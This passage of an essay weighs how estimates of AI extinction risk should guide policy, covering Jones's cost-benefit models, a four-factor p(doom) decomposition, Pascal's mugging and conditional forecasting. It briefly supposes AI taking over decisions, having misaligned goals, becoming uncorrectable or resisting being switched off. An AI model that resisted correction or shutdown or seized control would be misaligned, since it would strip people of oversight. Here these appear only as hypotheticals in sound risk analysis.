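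Jones reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of national income every year could be justified, provided the spending reduces the risk enough. In most of the scenarios he models, at least 1% a year is worth spending, even if future generations count for nothing. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but during the pandemic governments could count infections every week and see whether their measures were working.

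### When the exact figure matters

A decision to stop AI development is more sensitive to the exact risk, because it would also give up the benefits. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer for each year that people use it, but also brings some risk of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. In his simplest model, it is worth continuing for another year as long as

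$$\text{yearly risk} \times 6 \le 10\%$$

which means that the risk must be no higher than about 1.7% a year.

If the risk is 1% a year, people should therefore use the AI, at least for a while. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If every doubling is worth half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction.

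If the risk is 2% a year, they should stop immediately in both cases. Jones made up the 1% and the 2% as illustrations, and he thinks our uncertainty surely covers both. Christiano's estimates might vary by a factor of two from one day to the next, which on this model would be enough to change the answer from 40 years of rapid growth to an immediate halt.

Jones then considers a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk of extinction they should accept in return for different benefits.

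| Value of each doubling of income | 10% growth a year | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the previous one | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should go ahead in five of these nine cases and refuse in the other four. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to build the technology, because they value wealth and long life differently. Better health makes such a difference because it saves lives, which extinction would take, whereas extra money is worth less to people the richer they are.

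Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, because extinction would also prevent everything later generations might have done, so they would want lower limits than those in the table.

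One reader of Hanania's article on expert disagreement thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, a serious effort to make the risk far smaller. Both estimates justify the $100 billion programme, but they lead to different decisions about a halt. In the middle row of the table, with growth as the only benefit, 2% is low enough to go ahead, while 17% is more than three times the acceptable limit.

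Sometimes even an exact p(doom) wouldn't be enough to settle the matter. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the estimate into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are then misaligned (*p*₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't be corrected when they go wrong later (*p*₄). Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. After a takeover, humanity stays safe only if the AI has good goals and remains correctable, so

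$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\right]$$

Suppose p(doom) depends on four probabilities: that powerful AI arrives, that it takes over if it arrives, that it is misaligned if it takes over, and that it is uncorrectable if it starts out well. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. It is also about 19% if they are 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, respectively. But a successful ban would give up much more in the second case, where there is an 80% chance of a much richer world in which AI arrives and humanity stays safe, compared with 31% in the first.

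Growiec and Prettner therefore ask how much a government that cares about everyone's welfare should pay to remove the risk, rather than trying to estimate p(doom). They find that it should pay a great deal even if the risk is low. If it couldn't remove the risk completely, it might do better not to develop the technology at all. This conclusion changes only if people's enjoyment of extra wealth has no upper limit. They calculate what removing the risk would be worth, but nobody yet knows how to remove it.

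### Pascal's mugging

In all these calculations, the size of a possible loss or gain can make up for a low probability. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that takes this to an extreme. Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow, and when Pascal doubts him, he offers more. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger is honest, a return of 2,000 times the money would make handing over the wallet a good bet. Whenever Pascal gives a lower probability, the mugger names a bigger reward, and in the end Pascal hands over his wallet for a promise of a thousand quadrillion happy days of life.

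An argument about extinction can work the same way if it counts everyone who might ever live. Suppose 10¹⁶ people could live if humanity survives, and the risk from AI is only one in a billion. A $100 billion programme that cuts this risk by a tenth would save a million expected lives, at $100,000 each. Someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion can get the same price per life by assuming a thousand times as many future people. The estimate of the risk then hardly matters, because a large enough future would justify almost any expense at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's original wager on the existence of God, and think it is behind some people's conviction that AI should be society's top priority.

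The case for spending on safety doesn't have to rely on the value of future generations. The $12,000 per life in the earlier table counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of all future generations, because that argument would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

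A risk of 1%, or even 0.38%, is far larger than the probabilities that make the mugging absurd. People guard against much smaller risks each time they fasten a seat belt. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody knows the risk is as high as 0.38%, and at one in a million the $100 billion programme would fail the $10 million test even if it worked well. But a policymaker who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the AI experts' median of 3% is right, and no risk otherwise, should still put the risk at 0.03%. The programme would then cost about $400,000 per expected life saved. To reject it because the risk is too low, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the experts were wrong. Doubt that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth seems a more reasonable ground for rejecting it.

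The same kind of reasoning can lead people to build dangerous AI. In Jones's model, if every doubling of income is worth as much as the previous one, unlimited wealth is infinitely valuable, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers to assume a limit to how much good wealth can do anyone. A similar limit on what any reward is worth is one standard answer to the mugger, because it stops him from raising his offer indefinitely. Another is to trust him less the more he promises.

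### Ranges, conditions and smaller disasters

A range conveys more than a single number, but it's most useful when compared with the threshold for a particular decision. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament, from 0.25% to 12%, is entirely above the one-in-80,000 threshold for the $100 billion programme but spans the 4.9% limit in the middle row of Jones's table. A policymaker who accepted that range could therefore approve the research now, but would have to learn more before deciding on a halt. The superforecasters' range is less helpful even for the research decision, because a quarter of them gave estimates very close to zero.

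Policymakers also need to know how their own actions would change the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, recommends conditional forecasts for this reason. A 20% estimate is little help to an official who wants to know whether a new law would lower the risk. Forecasters could instead give one estimate assuming the law passes and another assuming it doesn't.

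This would also prevent a mistake that people can make with a single estimate. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth but were confident that a planned mission would divert it. They could truthfully put the risk of impact close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that. Similarly, some people may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to regulate AI, as another of Hanania's readers pointed out. Anyone who cites their figures to argue against regulation would be arguing to remove one of the reasons the figures were low.

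Conditional estimates also help expose confused thinking. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, he would raise his estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times his original estimate. He might have missed the contradiction if he had said only that the attack would make him "more concerned". However, we can never fully check a pair of conditional forecasts, such as the risk if a law passes and the risk if it doesn't, because only one of the conditions will occur.

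Sarma and colleagues also suggest planning for several futures without first agreeing on their probabilities, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. Governments would decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. This avoids a lot of fruitless argument, but planners must still judge which dangers, unlike an alien invasion, are likely enough to deserve a plan.

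Plans have the advantage of describing what might happen. Harford retells the story of a large mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company hadn't considered that people would get much of that power from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know that p(doom) was exactly 10% and still not know whether to guard against terrorists using an obedient AI or against an AI that nobody could switch off.

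Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI milestones and of AI's effects on work and the economy, because people can check them. Even these forecasts need careful reading. When they wrote their essay, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because Metaculus had defined human intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

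People can also check forecasts of smaller disasters, such as those of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, but it is hard to extrapolate from, for example, 80 deaths to eight billion. Astronomers can make a similar extrapolation because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroids get larger. For AI, we would have to guess. If disasters become three times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, one that kills eight billion people is about 6,600 times rarer than one that kills 80. If they become ten times rarer, it is 100 million times rarer. And an AI that deliberately took control might kill everyone without causing any smaller disasters first, in which case neither calculation would apply.
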